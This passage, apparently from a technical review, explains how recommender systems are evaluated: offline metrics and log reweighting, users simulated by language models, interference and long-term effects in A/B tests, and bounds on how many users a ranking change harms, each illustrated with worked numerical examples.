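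The MovieLens comparison focused on whether a model's top ten contained films that people were very interested in watching. The best ordinary test put about 65% of pairs of models in the same order as the fuller record did, compared with 50% by chance. The model that came first on the fuller record came 40th on that test. For KuaiRec, every ordinary test did worse than chance, agreeing with the fuller record on only about 20–40% of pairs, so the model with the lower score was usually the better choice.

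Other datasets may not show such a reversal. The researchers treated viewing times in KuaiRec as ratings, which may have hurt some models in the ordinary tests, and they could not separate earlier views from later ones. The fuller records are also imperfect because wanting to watch a film differs from being glad to have watched it.

### Choices that the old ranking influenced

Even a user's recorded choices partly reflect the old ranking, as when Tom watches short clips at midnight because the app offered them. Chaney and colleagues studied the resulting feedback loop by simulating communities of 100 users with fixed tastes. At each step, every user picked one item based on how appealing it looked and how high it ranked in their list. They compared four common types of recommender with random recommendations and with ideal ones based on the users' true tastes.

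Training the recommenders only once made users' choices slightly more alike than they were under the ideal recommendations, but the effect soon faded. Retraining them at every step on choices the recommendations had influenced kept making users' choices more alike, without a corresponding gain in how much users enjoyed the items. The users who did worst tended to be those whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbour's.

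This early result comes from a simple simulation in which nobody's tastes change and nobody can leave. In later simulations by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, recommenders could change users' tastes as well as their choices. There is also some evidence from real users. In the seven-week experiment on X, users followed accounts that the algorithm had shown them. An evaluator who later treated those follows as independent evidence of the users' interests would credit the algorithm with matching preferences it had helped to create.

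### Reweighting the log

If the old system chose partly at random, engineers can correct for how often it showed each item. The standard method is inverse propensity scoring, where an item's propensity is the probability that the old system would show it. The formula is:

Estimate = (1/n) × Σ rᵢ × π_new(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π_old(aᵢ | xᵢ)

Here n is the number of recorded showings, and Σ sums over them. For showing i, aᵢ is the item shown, xᵢ is what the system knew about the user and the situation, and rᵢ is the outcome, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click. π_old and π_new are the probabilities that the old and new rankings would show aᵢ given xᵢ. The formula gives a click more weight if the new ranking is more likely than the old one to show that item in that situation.

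Suppose the old ranking shows item A 90% of the time and item B 10%, and engineers want to estimate how often users would click if a new ranking reversed those shares.

| Item | Showings | Clicks | Weight of each click | Weighted clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 90 | 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 | 10 |
| B | 100 | 20 | 0.9/0.1 = 9 | 180 |
| Total | 1,000 | 110 | | 190 |

The estimate for the new ranking is (90 × 0.1/0.9 + 20 × 0.9/0.1)/1,000 = 19%, compared with 11% under the old one.

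However, 18 of those 19 percentage points come from only 20 clicks. If B had happened to receive 15 clicks, the estimate would be 14.5%, and with 25 clicks, 23.5%. A 95% confidence interval that accounts only for chance variation in B's clicks runs from about 12% to 26%.

Engineers can make such estimates more stable in several ways. One is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of showings. If the log contained 110 showings of B and 890 of A, with the same click rates as before, the basic formula would give 20.8%, but the adjusted one would give 19.1%. Another is to cap large weights, which makes the estimate less noisy but biases it. With a cap of 5, the 20 clicks on B in the original log would count as 100, and the estimate would be 11%, so the new ranking would appear to be no better than the old one.

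A doubly robust estimate combines the weights with a model's predictions. Suppose a model predicts that users will click on A 10% of the time and on B 15% of the time. The predicted click rate for the new ranking is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 15% = 14.5%. But the log has five more clicks on B than the model predicted, and giving each a weight of 9 adds 4.5 percentage points, which brings the estimate to 19%. The estimate is called doubly robust because it is right on average if either the predictions or the recorded probabilities are right. Good predictions also reduce the noise, but a model can't learn much about B from 20 clicks.

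### Where reweighting fails

Weighting can't correct for an item that the old ranking never showed. Suppose a new ranking shows a new video, C, half the time, B 45% of the time and A 5% of the time. The formula gives a click rate of 9.5%, because the log has no clicks on C. Even if the click rates for A and B are right, the true overall rate could be anything from 9.5%, if nobody clicks on C, to 59.5%, if everyone does.

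Estimating performance from logs is much harder when the system recommends whole lists. There are about 10³⁰ ways to choose and order ten videos from a catalogue of 1,000, so the log will contain almost none of the lists that a new system would produce. Methods designed for lists reduce the noise, but they still need records of what the old system showed (Bonin, Heuillet and Durand, 2025, *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs*).

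The weights can also be wrong because of hidden confounding, where something missing from the log affected both what the system showed and how users responded. Suppose the app showed B only to the 10% of visitors who had just searched for it, but did not record the searches. Those visitors clicked on B 20% of the time, while everyone else would click on it 5% of the time. If all visitors click on A 10% of the time, the new ranking would actually get clicks on about 7% of showings, which is worse than the old ranking's 11%, but the formula would still give 19%. A platform can avoid this by choosing some recommendations at random and recording the probabilities.

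### Leaked answers and smaller catalogues

Researchers can also inflate scores by how they divide the data. A common test for models that predict a user's next choice hides each user's last choice and trains the model on the rest. If Tom's last view was in March and other users' records run until June, the model trains on three months of data from after the view it has to predict. It may learn that a video posted in March later became a hit and rank it highly for Tom, using information that a live recommender would not have had at the time.

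Liu (2025) finds in *Methodological and Extrinsic Challenges in Offline Evaluation of Recommender Systems* that such data leakage leads researchers to overestimate performance significantly. Liu also cites an influential 2019 study that found, on closer inspection, that much of the field's reported progress was smaller than claimed.

To save computing time, researchers often rank each hidden choice against a sample of items instead of the whole catalogue, which can make a model look better than it is. A video ranked 500th out of a million will usually come first against 1,000 videos picked at random, although few users would scroll down to it in a real feed.

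It is less clear whether sampling leads researchers to choose the wrong model. Liu found that sampled scores agreed with full scores more than earlier studies suggested, and that sampled scores could be better at distinguishing between models. Parajuli and colleagues compared the two methods on MovieLens. A sample weighted towards popular films was slightly better than the full catalogue for identifying models with good top-ten lists, but the full catalogue was much better for lists of 100. On KuaiRec, neither method was useful.

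### How well offline scores predict A/B tests

Companies can check offline scores against live experiments, and how well the two agree varies widely. *Scaling Laws for Online Advertisement Retrieval* (2024) compared models at an early stage of an advertising system, where differences in NDCG, an offline ranking score, accounted for about 32% of the variation in revenue gains. Offline scores were more closely related to revenue at the next stage of the same system.

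Different offline scores may also predict different outcomes. *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact* (2025) reports that one new offline measure predicted how often people at the online shop OTTO bought something after clicking. To predict the number of units sold, OTTO multiplied that measure by recall at 20, the share of hidden choices that appear in the top 20. A shop that checks its offline scores only against clicks could therefore choose a ranking that sells less.

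Netflix has had more success with reweighting. *Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong et al., 2026) describes how the company estimates the engagement its homepage would lose if it removed a row of titles and the recommender filled the gap. Netflix deliberately tries some alternatives and records the probability of each choice. It limits extreme probabilities and leaves out rows with fewer than 100 observations. In 11 A/B tests that removed rows, the estimates accounted for 82% of the variation in the results.

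This is good evidence that the method can work when a company records the right data. But there were only 11 tests, and removing a row is a smaller change than replacing the whole ranking. A new ranking might show many users titles that the old one rarely offered them.

### Users simulated by language models

A language model can estimate how Tom would react to a new video from its description, even if the log contains no views of that video. Several groups have therefore built simulated users to test recommenders.

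In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) create a simulated user for each real one. A language model infers an age, occupation and personality from part of the person's history. The system then invents a daily routine, including the person's location, mood and budget. The researchers also train the model on written explanations of why real people made their recorded choices. The simulated user goes through pages of recommendations, decides what to open and when to leave, and remembers earlier sessions. *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar system that can also use images.

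Bonin and colleagues use a simpler method. They give a language model a user's history and two lists, ask which list the user would prefer, and rank recommenders by how often their lists win. The rankings stayed stable when the researchers changed how much accuracy, novelty and variety counted, whereas reweighted logs were reliable only when the goal matched the recorded behaviour. But stable rankings can still be wrong, since a rule that always preferred the list with longer titles would also produce them. The researchers checked the model's preferences against scores calculated from Spotify playlists and news clicks, not against people's opinions of the same lists. They recommend the method for choosing which systems to A/B test, not as a replacement for A/B tests.

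### Checking simulated users against real people

Some of the checks are much harder than others. When the real person had rated half of the films on a list, Bougie and colleagues' simulated users distinguished the rated films from the rest with 82% accuracy. They also scored 4.6 out of 5 for seeming human, but this is weak evidence because another language model gave the score.

Predicting exactly what someone will do next is harder. *AlignUSER* (2026), an earlier paper from the same team, tested this on online shopping records. GPT-4.1 without special training got 22% of actions right, and the best version of the team's simulator got 53%. The later simulator with daily routines got only 35% on the same data, according to Bougie and colleagues. *AlignUSER* warns that simulating how people use social media feeds may require further components, such as a lasting memory.

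An evaluator may not need to predict each action if the totals are right. Bougie and colleagues simulated 55 past A/B tests from a food recommendation service, and their estimates matched the real results more closely than earlier simulators' estimates did. But they measured the number of pages people visited, and someone may visit more pages because nothing on the first one appeals to them.

*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 11 language models could predict what 200 Kuaishou users did next, using three months of their activity, including videos, shopping and searches. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 45 out of 100 overall, while three human annotators averaged 56 on a smaller set of the same kinds of task. The models did learn something about individuals. When one model was given another person's history, its predictions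 fell from moderately useful to no better than guessing.

The simulated users also responded positively too often. Real people did so, for example with a like or a purchase, in fewer than 10% of cases, and the models overestimated such engagement by 40–60%. The simulated users were too polite when they complained to customer service, and too similar to one another. Among real users, behaviour varied only 29% as much within one person over time as it did between people. Among simulated users, the figure was 70–87%, which made them much harder to tell apart. An app that tested ranking B on such users might get the average roughly right and still miss that Maya and Tom respond differently.

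All the models in that study date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. But similar problems appear in other settings. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compared simulated customers with people in 2,790 real sales conversations. After a sales pitch, the simulated customers kept deliberating 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real ones, and the simulation was least accurate for people who decided not to buy. The equivalent for a feed would be failing to predict who closes the app. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026) add in *Verifiable User Simulation for Search and Recommendation Systems* that models can respond in biased ways to a user's language, education or culture, and that the reason for a simulated user's choice is often hard to find.

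Using several models does not remove errors that they share. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six models answer 60 survey questions as if they were people from 12 countries. About 58% of the variation in their errors was common to all six, so their agreement was often misleading. Roughly two-thirds of that shared error was the same in every country and cancelled out in comparisons between countries. Even so, 64% of the comparisons precise enough to judge were wrong by more than ten percentage points.

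This cancelling of errors may help with recommenders. If simulated users are equally overenthusiastic about rankings A and B, the estimated difference between the rankings could still be accurate. It would be inaccurate if the simulated users never tired of short clips and B showed more of those clips than A.

### Why a perfect estimate of clicks would not be enough

Even if the video app could predict without error how every user would respond to every video, those predictions would not show whether Tom would be glad of his extra 20 minutes a day under B. Parajuli and colleagues note that even an offline evaluation with complete data might miss long-term satisfaction and the effects of the app's design and of feedback loops.

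Guo and colleagues say that the outcome in the reweighting formula could be retention instead of clicks. It could also be a survey answer, but Kuaishou gets less than one answer per 10,000 views. At that rate, an app that showed B 10% of the time would need more than 2 million showings in total to collect 20 answers about B. Those answers would also come from people who saw B occasionally in a feed of mostly A, and they might feel differently after a month of mostly B.

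## Running experiments on a live recommender

An A/B test can show some of the video app's users ranking B for a month while others keep ranking A. Random assignment avoids the hidden confounding that can distort estimates from logs, because it makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways the app does not record.

The company wants to know how much better or worse users would fare if everyone had B instead of A. The test measures this accurately only if one user's assignment does not affect another user's outcome. When it does, statisticians call this interference. A vaccine trial within a single village, for example, will probably have interference because vaccinated people protect their neighbours. The comparison group then stays healthier than it otherwise would, so the vaccine looks less useful than it is. Tests of recommenders are also prone to interference, because users can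 affect one another through the software without meeting.

### When both rankings learn from the same data

Many recommenders keep retraining on recent behaviour, and in an ordinary A/B test both algorithms train on the pooled behaviour of both groups. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting error symbiosis bias.

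Suppose ranking A regularly shows new videos to a few users to find out who likes them, while ranking B shows only videos that have already done well. Given the same data, each user would watch 4 more minutes a day with B, because B doesn't show them flops. But A's trials produce data that improves both rankings. That data adds 10 minutes a day per user if everyone is on A, 2 if everyone is on B, and 6 if half are on each.

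| | Minutes from the ranking itself | Minutes from the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users on A in a half-and-half test | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| Users on B in a half-and-half test | 38 | 6 | 44 |
| Everyone on A | 34 | 10 | 44 |
| Everyone on B | 38 | 2 | 40 |

The test puts B ahead by 4 minutes, but launching B would lose 4 minutes. Both groups benefit equally from the shared data, so the test measures how well each ranking uses the data but not how much data it contributes. If B were the ranking that tried new videos, the test would understate its value instead of overstating it.

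Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, work out when this bias makes the worse algorithm look better. They study a "greedy" algorithm, which always recommends the option with the best average so far. Suppose viewers like 80% of one creator's videos and 20% of another's. If the first viewer of the better creator dislikes the video and the first viewer of the worse creator likes one, a greedy algorithm running alone will recommend the worse creator forever, because the better creator's average stays at zero and the worse creator's stays above it. In a test with shared data, the other algorithm keeps trying both creators, so the greedy one soon has accurate averages. The greedy algorithm then appears to win, and the company launches it in place of the algorithm whose data it relied on.

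The paper proves that the greedy algorithm's expected losses grow in proportion to the number of users when it runs alone, but stay below a fixed limit when it shares data with common algorithms that explore. When one algorithm does worse because it explores too much, the test still identifies the better one, at least for the two families of algorithms in the proof. The paper uses simple models in which every user has the same tastes and the options never change.

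Companies usually start a test on a small share of users and increase that share in stages, which can reveal the problem. If the average across all users falls as more of them get the apparent winner, that version may actually be worse. In the example above, the overall average would be 43.6 minutes with 10% of users on B and 42 minutes with 50%. A fall can also have other causes, such as good weather, so Li, Wang and Wang treat it as a reason to investigate.

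Brennan and colleagues also found signs of shared-data bias on a recommender with millions of users. The test boosted recently published content in some countries but not in others. In the countries without the boost, engagement with recent content increased more where people's viewing overlapped more with that of the boosted countries, probably because the shared model had learned which new items were good. This would make the boost look less effective than it was. The evidence is a correlation across countries, which they acknowledge is not a rigorous test.

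### A new ranking in a world shaped by the old one

A's data may also lack what B needs. Suppose B is good at finding videos by little-known creators, and the app tests it on 1% of users. Few of those videos would get enough views to catch on, and the training data would still mostly reflect what A shows. In *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, Zheng and Zhao (2025) use "algorithm adaptation bias" to mean the gap between a change's effect in a limited test and its effect after a full launch. For example, on Roblox, the online game platform where they work, a new ranking might recommend a multiplayer game to so few people that they find nobody to play with.

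Zheng and Zhao argue that the bias usually favours the existing ranking. Their company redesigned its thumbnail images and launched the change in two phases, to different groups of users. A/B tests before each launch found no significant effect on the main measures, but the company found an improvement afterwards. One possible reason is that creators had made new thumbnails to suit the format. Changes to the ranking formula also did better after launch than in tests. The paper gives no figures for either case, and the effect of a change is harder to separate from growth or seasonal variation after a full launch than in an A/B test.

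Running the test at several sizes can help here too. If B's advantage over A grows as B's share of users rises from 5% to 50%, B may do even better at full launch. Zheng and Zhao caution that even a 50/50 test only approximates a full launch.

### Competition between creators, and what they choose to post

Companies can test some changes only by assigning creators to groups. Suppose a video app boosts the videos of a random half of its creators, each of whom previously got 100 views a day. If viewers don't spend more time watching, the boosted creators might rise to 120 views and the others fall to 80. Comparing the groups would suggest a gain of 50%, although boosting everyone would leave each creator with 100 views.

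*Estimating Treatment Effects under Algorithmic Interference* (2024) shows that this crowding out can severely bias a simple comparison of averages. *Correcting for Interference in Experiments* (2023) describes the same problem at Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, where creators compete for viewers' free time, attention and battery life. The paper proposes a statistical correction that, in its experiments, had 99% lower mean squared error than existing methods.

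Creators can also change what they make. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that ranking rewards some messages, shows people what spreads and gradually changes what is available to everyone. A test that compares individual users can miss this completely. Suppose B ranks exaggerated titles higher. While B serves 1% of users, creators gain little by exaggerating, so the titles stay as they are and the test shows little difference. If B serves half of all users, creators may exaggerate for everyone, and the test will again show little difference because people on A see the same bad titles.

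Clementson's piece is a commentary, and the evidence for the argument is still fairly indirect. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (2026) cites research in which creators who believed that algorithms favour provocative content changed their work accordingly, some by using clickbait or conspiracy theories. That research doesn't measure how much worse the overall supply of content becomes.

Economic models suggest that the effect could go either way. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) models a platform that shows viewers only their preferred kind of content, and only above a minimum quality. Able creators then make just enough effort to reach the minimum, and less able ones drop out. Showing some viewers content that is not worth their time can raise quality for others, because the extra attention encourages creators. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator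 Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (2024) similarly finds that the amount of exploration that suits users now may differ from the amount that keeps creators producing.

### Keeping the groups apart

Several designs reduce interference by separating the two groups more thoroughly.

| Design | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Separate data | Each ranking trains only on its own group's behaviour | Both rankings have less data, which may hurt one more than the other |
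| Clusters | Everyone in a country, or in a group with similar tastes, gets the same ranking | Results are less precise, and people in different clusters still watch some of the same things |
| Two-sided | The company divides both users and creators, and each group of users sees only its own group of creators | Everyone has fewer videos to choose from |
| Switchback | Everyone gets A for a while, then B, and so on | The effects of one period can carry over into the next |

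Separating the data is simple in principle, but if B has 10% of users, B learns from a ninth as much data as A. A fairer test compares B with an equally small group on A and leaves the other 80% of users out of the analysis. The company also has to train and store more models, which gets expensive when it runs many tests at once. Separating the data still doesn't capture how each recommender would change what creators post. An evaluator could capture this by assigning whole countries to A or B for long enough that creators adapt to their own audiences, although creators with international audiences would blur the difference.

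Brennan and colleagues compared the first three designs with an ordinary test in simulations of 100 users and 1,000 items. In the worst cases, the ordinary test overestimated almost tenfold how often users would accept an algorithm's recommendations. All three designs reduced this error. In the main comparison, the two-sided design did best and clusters did worst, but clusters avoided the new errors that come from giving an algorithm less data or fewer items.

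### What isolation costs

In *The Price of Isolation* (2026), Shen, Li and their colleagues at Snap measured how a two-sided design affects a large short-video platform. They ran an A/A test, in which every group gets the same ranking, so any difference must come from the design. One group of viewers could see exploration content (new or little-known posts) from 70% of creators, an equally large group from only 10%, and a smaller group from 2%.

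| Engagement with exploration content, compared with the 70% group | 10% of creators | 2% of creators |
|---|---|---|
| Posts viewed | −1.2% | −7.6% |
| Viewing time | −12.3% | −29.8% |
| Posts watched to the end | −19.0% | −41.8% |

People opened nearly as many posts in the 10% group but gave up on more of them. The effects on the whole feed were about a tenth as large, partly because viewers spent slightly more time on established content. However, companies that use two-sided tests often do so to study new content, where the losses are largest.

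The likely reason is that the best of 100 videos is usually a worse match for a viewer than the best of 1,000. Shen and colleagues model the loss as

Loss = 1 − p^(1/α)

where p is the share of the catalogue that remains and α is lower when exceptional matches are much better than ordinary ones. Going from 70% to 10% of creators leaves a seventh of the catalogue. An α of 14.9 reproduces the 12.3% loss of viewing time, since the researchers chose it to fit. With the same α, the formula predicts a loss of 21% for the 2% group, well short of the actual 30%.

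The formula did better in a separate experiment that removed a random 10% of the catalogue for each viewer. It predicted a 0.7% fall in viewing time, and the actual fall was 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 1.9%. The formula does not include the size of the catalogue, so it implies that a platform could not avoid the loss by expanding its catalogue. Under other formulas that fit the data about as well, expansion does help, but very slowly.

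In a real test of A against B, both groups would have the smaller catalogue, so most of the loss would cancel out. But the test would still measure a poorer service than the one the company plans to launch. If B's main strength is finding rare videos that suit a particular user, a test that removes most of those videos will understate it. Creators confined to a tenth of the audience also submitted 2.4% fewer posts, and those confined to a fiftieth submitted 3.6% fewer.

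According to the model, keeping the loss of viewing time below 5% would require 47% of all viewers and creators in each group, so the platform could run only one such test at a time. No test with two groups could keep the loss of completed posts below 5%, because each group would need more than half of all viewers and creators. Shen and colleagues recommend estimating these losses beforehand and choosing another design if they are too high.

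### The celebrity sleep reminders

A switchback test works best when the effects of one period fade before the next begins. An experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms suggests that a small change can affect recommendations for weeks.

In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform raised the ranking scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. The boost ended for each user once one of the videos had appeared in their feed. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 who had the normal ranking.

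About 18% of the first group received a reminder to go to bed, compared with 2% of the second. But the first group used the app 14.75% more late at night than the second, and 2.18% more overall. The platform removed the boost after the week, but late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. Overall use stayed about 1% higher for six weeks before the difference faded.

The groups' recommendations also differed, and not only in videos of celebrities. The changes in this table are relative to the control group's share.

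| Category | Share of control group's recommendations | Difference during the campaign | Difference over the next eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 3.92% | +3.9% | +3.9% |
| Anime | 3.19% | +2.2% | +2.5% |
| Sports | 1.83% | +1.2% | +1.3% |
| Celebrity entertainment | 2.03% | +1.5% | +0.6% |
| Music | 3.80% | −1.3% | −1.0% |
| Cars | 2.33% | −1.5% | −1.8% |
| Current affairs | 0.61% | −1.8% | −1.3% |
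| Books | 1.26% | −2.4% | −2.4% |

These shifts are small. The share for games rose from 3.92% to about 4.07%, or one to two more videos in every thousand. But the shifts lasted and were largest in categories that fans of celebrity videos already tended to see.

Luo and colleagues think the system had underestimated some users' interest in celebrities and similar entertainment. The campaign caused it to show such videos, people watched them, and the system retrained on the new viewing data. The researchers point out that viewing of live streams, which the feed's ranking does not control, did not change. This counts against the idea that the campaign simply made people like the app more.

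However, they observed the recommendations, not what the model had learned. The app takes the time of day into account, so people who stayed up later may have seen more games because it offers more games at night. The effect is also surprisingly large. If it came only from the extra people who received a reminder, one video of less than thirty seconds must have nearly doubled their late-night use.

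Interference probably made the measured effects slightly too small, because the system also trained the control group's recommendations on the treated users' behaviour. Luo and colleagues expect this to matter little when only 10% of users are treated. An evaluator would have called the campaign a success by looking only at engagement, and would have missed most of its duration by looking only at that week.

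### Effects that fade, grow or reverse

People may explore a new feature because it is new and then lose interest, which is called a novelty effect. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities, gives an example from Pinterest. When Pinterest added notification badges to its app, the number of daily users rose by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. Because of novelty effects, some platforms ignore the first few days of a test.

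Other effects grow over time. Participants said that a change in ranking can take about a month to reach half of its eventual effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its final size at a steady rate, a two-week test will detect little more than a quarter of it. At the music service Pandora, the effects of showing more or fewer adverts could more than double between two months and a year.

Most participants thought it rare for an effect to change direction. Microsoft found no experiment in which a significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. But the exceptions often involve changes to the quality of what people see, which matter a great deal for user value.

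| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook turned off some quality rules, including penalties for clickbait, for a random group | Activity higher by most measures after a month | Activity lower after two years |
| Facebook sent only the more relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent higher after a year |
| YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time higher after three months |

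In each case, a two-week test would have shown an effect in the wrong direction. Nobody knows how many similar cases companies have missed, because they rarely run long tests and tend to stop those that start badly. Short tests also include too few occasional users, who may be affected differently.

The first row of the table describes a long-term holdout group, a random set of users whom a company leaves out of a change for months or years. The video app could launch B and keep 2% of users on A. This is the most direct way to measure a lasting effect, but the company has to maintain A and may give those users worse service. If the company keeps improving B in the meantime, the final comparison will measure all the improvements together.

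In a holdout, the platform adapts to B instead of A. Once 98% of users have B, ranking A is trained mostly on those users' behaviour, and creators make videos that suit B. The comparison shows how B affects one person's feed on a platform that has adopted it, but not what the platform would have been like without B.

### Predicting the long term from the short term

Most companies don't want to wait a year for each decision, so they use short-term measures as proxies for long-term outcomes. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) describes a formal version of this called the surrogate index. The company uses historical data to train a model that predicts a long-term outcome from short-term ones. It then runs a short test, predicts the long-term outcome for every user, and compares the average predictions for A and B.

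Suppose the app's developers want to predict how many days people will be active over the next six months. In their past data, each extra minute watched per day in the first two weeks is associated with 0.5 more active days, and each extra channel watched with 2 more. If B adds 4 minutes of daily watch time and reduces the number of channels watched by 0.5, the predicted effect is 4 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 2 = +1 active day.

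The key assumption, known as surrogacy, is that the ranking affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term measures. Given someone's minutes and channels, knowing whether they had A or B should not improve the forecast. The index also relies on comparability, the assumption that early and later behaviour are related in the same way in the test as in the historical data.

A change may raise the proxy in a way that does not improve the outcome. In the past, people may have watched for longer because they found something they loved, which also brought them back. If B adds its 4 minutes by starting the next video automatically, those minutes may not bring anyone back. The index would still count them as 2 extra days, but the true effect would be a loss of 1 day because of the narrower choice of channels. Researchers use the term surrogate paradox for cases where the proxy and the long-term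 outcome move in opposite directions.

A workshop participant described how teams can cause this failure themselves. If engagement on day 7 has predicted engagement on day 60, a team might send everyone a notification every seven days. Day-7 engagement would rise, but it would no longer predict day-60 engagement as it had before.

B could also affect the outcome in a way the proxies don't measure. A user might watch as much as the index predicts for two weeks, but sleep badly all winter and then delete the app. A permanent change to a ranking is especially likely to violate the assumption that the proxies capture the whole effect, because it keeps affecting people after the test ends.

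Even the relationship in the historical data may not be causal. People with more free time watch more now and return more later, so getting someone to watch more will not necessarily make them return. In a 21-month experiment at Pandora, methods that relied on observational data often gave biased estimates of the long-term effect, and sometimes got its sign wrong. The confidence intervals around a surrogate index do not account for this bias, so they can be too narrow.

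The predictions can still be useful for decisions despite these problems. *PROXIMA* (2026) cites a study of 1,098 versions in 200 of Netflix's A/B tests, in which predictions made after 14 days were consistent with the results after 63 days 95% of the time. When the predictions favoured a launch, the later results agreed in 79% of cases. The 95% may make the predictions look better than they are, for the same reason as the spam filter's 97%. If most changes are not worth launching, a method can agree with the later results by rejecting nearly everything. The later results also came after only 63 days, while the effect of Facebook's clickbait rules took two years to show.

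Sigerson and colleagues report that complicated indexes often fail to beat the simplest proxy, the short-term effect on the long-term measure itself. For example, the app could use the change in daily users after two weeks to predict the change after six months. Decision-makers also trust a number more readily when someone can explain why it changed.

Instead of using observational data, companies can check which short-term effects in past experiments were followed by long-term ones. This removes much of the problem with free time, but it requires at least as many long experiments as there are proxies in the index. Chance can also create a false pattern, because if slightly keener users land in one group, both its short-term and long-term figures will be higher even if the change did nothing. One solution is to split each experiment's users at random into two halves, then measure the short-term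 effect in one half and the long-term effect in the other.

Lessons from one kind of change may not apply to another, so an index that works for notifications could mislead a team that is testing a ranking. The workshop concluded that a company can't validate any index without running some long experiments. If the video app can run only a few, it should probably use them for changes to the quality of what people see, where short tests seem most likely to get the direction of the long-term effect wrong.

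## Calculating how many users a change could harm

Even a year-long experiment with no interference would not show whether ranking B was good for Tom. If the app gives him B, we can observe whether he stays, but not whether he would have stayed under A. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023) describes the same problem in medicine, where a doctor who sees a patient recover after treatment still doesn't know whether the patient would have recovered without it.

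Suppose, impossibly, that the company could see both outcomes for four users.

| User | Usual viewing | Stays under A | Stays under B | Individual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | Heavy | No | Yes | +1 |
| Priya | Heavy | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Tom | Light | Yes | No | −1 |
| Sam | Light | No | No | 0 |

The individual effect is a person's outcome under B minus their outcome under A, where staying counts as 1 and leaving as 0. The average effect is zero across all four people, +0.5 among the heavy users and −0.5 among the light ones. Only Tom does worse under B, so the fraction harmed is one in four.

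A real A/B test fills in only one of the two columns for each user. It can still estimate the average of each column, which is enough to calculate the average effects. But the fraction of users harmed also depends on which outcomes belong to the same user, and the test doesn't show that.

### Anywhere from 0% to 40%

Suppose that 60% of users stay under A and 60% stay under B, so the average effect is zero. B may have made no difference to anyone, or it may have driven some users away and kept an equal number who would otherwise have left. The table shows three possibilities, as percentages of all users.

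| | Least harm | In between | Most harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay under either ranking | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Stay only under A (harmed by B) | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Stay only under B (helped by B) | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Leave under either ranking | 40 | 20 | 0 |

All three would produce the same A/B test result, however many users took part. At most 40% of users could be harmed, because only 40% leave under B.

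Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives the general rule for yes-or-no outcomes. If a is the share who stay under A and b is the share who stay under B, then

Least possible fraction harmed = the larger of a − b and 0

Greatest possible fraction harmed = the smaller of a and 1 − b

Without more information or assumptions, no method can narrow this range. Kallus proves that an experiment can determine the exact fraction only when all users with the same recorded characteristics have the same outcome under at least one of the rankings. For example, if every user would stay under A, then B must have harmed everyone who leaves under B.

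### Splitting users into heavy and light

Information about users can narrow the range. Suppose half of the app's users are heavy users and half are light users, and the company applies the rule to each group separately.

| Group | Stay under A | Stay under B | Average effect (points) | Least harm | Most harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 90% | 96% | +6 | 0% | 4% |
| Light users | 30% | 24% | −6 | 6% | 30% |
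| All users | 60% | 60% | 0 | 3% | 17% |

The company now knows that B harms between 3% and 17% of its users, although the average effect is still zero. The harm can't exceed 17% because few heavy users leave under B and few light users stay under A. The company can't tell which users B harms. Kallus suggests starting with groups whose average effect is negative, here the light users, but B may also have harmed up to 4% of the heavy users.

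The range shrinks as the company gets better at predicting who will stay. In one of Kallus's simulations, it narrows from 0–50% to exactly 25% as users' characteristics become more informative. Liang and Wu (2025), in *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*, also calculate bounds by grouping people by known characteristics, without untestable assumptions.

Real characteristics are often less informative. Kallus used data from a large French experiment on counselling for unemployed people to study the effect of replacing a privately run programme with a public one. The outcome was whether someone had a job within six months. The characteristics narrowed the range only somewhat but raised its lower end above zero, even after allowing for chance. So although the public programme had a slightly better average effect, it would leave some people unemployed who would have found work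 through the private one.

In a large randomised experiment, a poor model of the users makes Kallus's bounds wider than necessary but does not invalidate them. Interference is a more serious problem, because the bounds assume there is none.

### Assumptions and extra data that narrow the range

The worst case of 40% is implausible because it requires that nobody would leave under both rankings, and some people will lose interest in any video app. In *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes*, Wu, Ding and colleagues (2024) consider the mild assumption that, among similar people, those who do well under one option are no less likely than others to do well under the other. The largest fraction that could be harmed is then a × (1 − b), the same as if the two outcomes were unrelated. This lowers the maximum from 40% to 24% when it is calculated for all users together, and from 17% to 13.2%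 when it is calculated separately for heavy and light users.

The assumption is reasonable for many medical treatments, because healthier patients tend to do better either way. It may fail for rankings. If ranking A suits people who like documentaries and B suits people who like short clips, users who stay under A could be less likely than others to stay under B, and an ordinary A/B test can't show whether they are.

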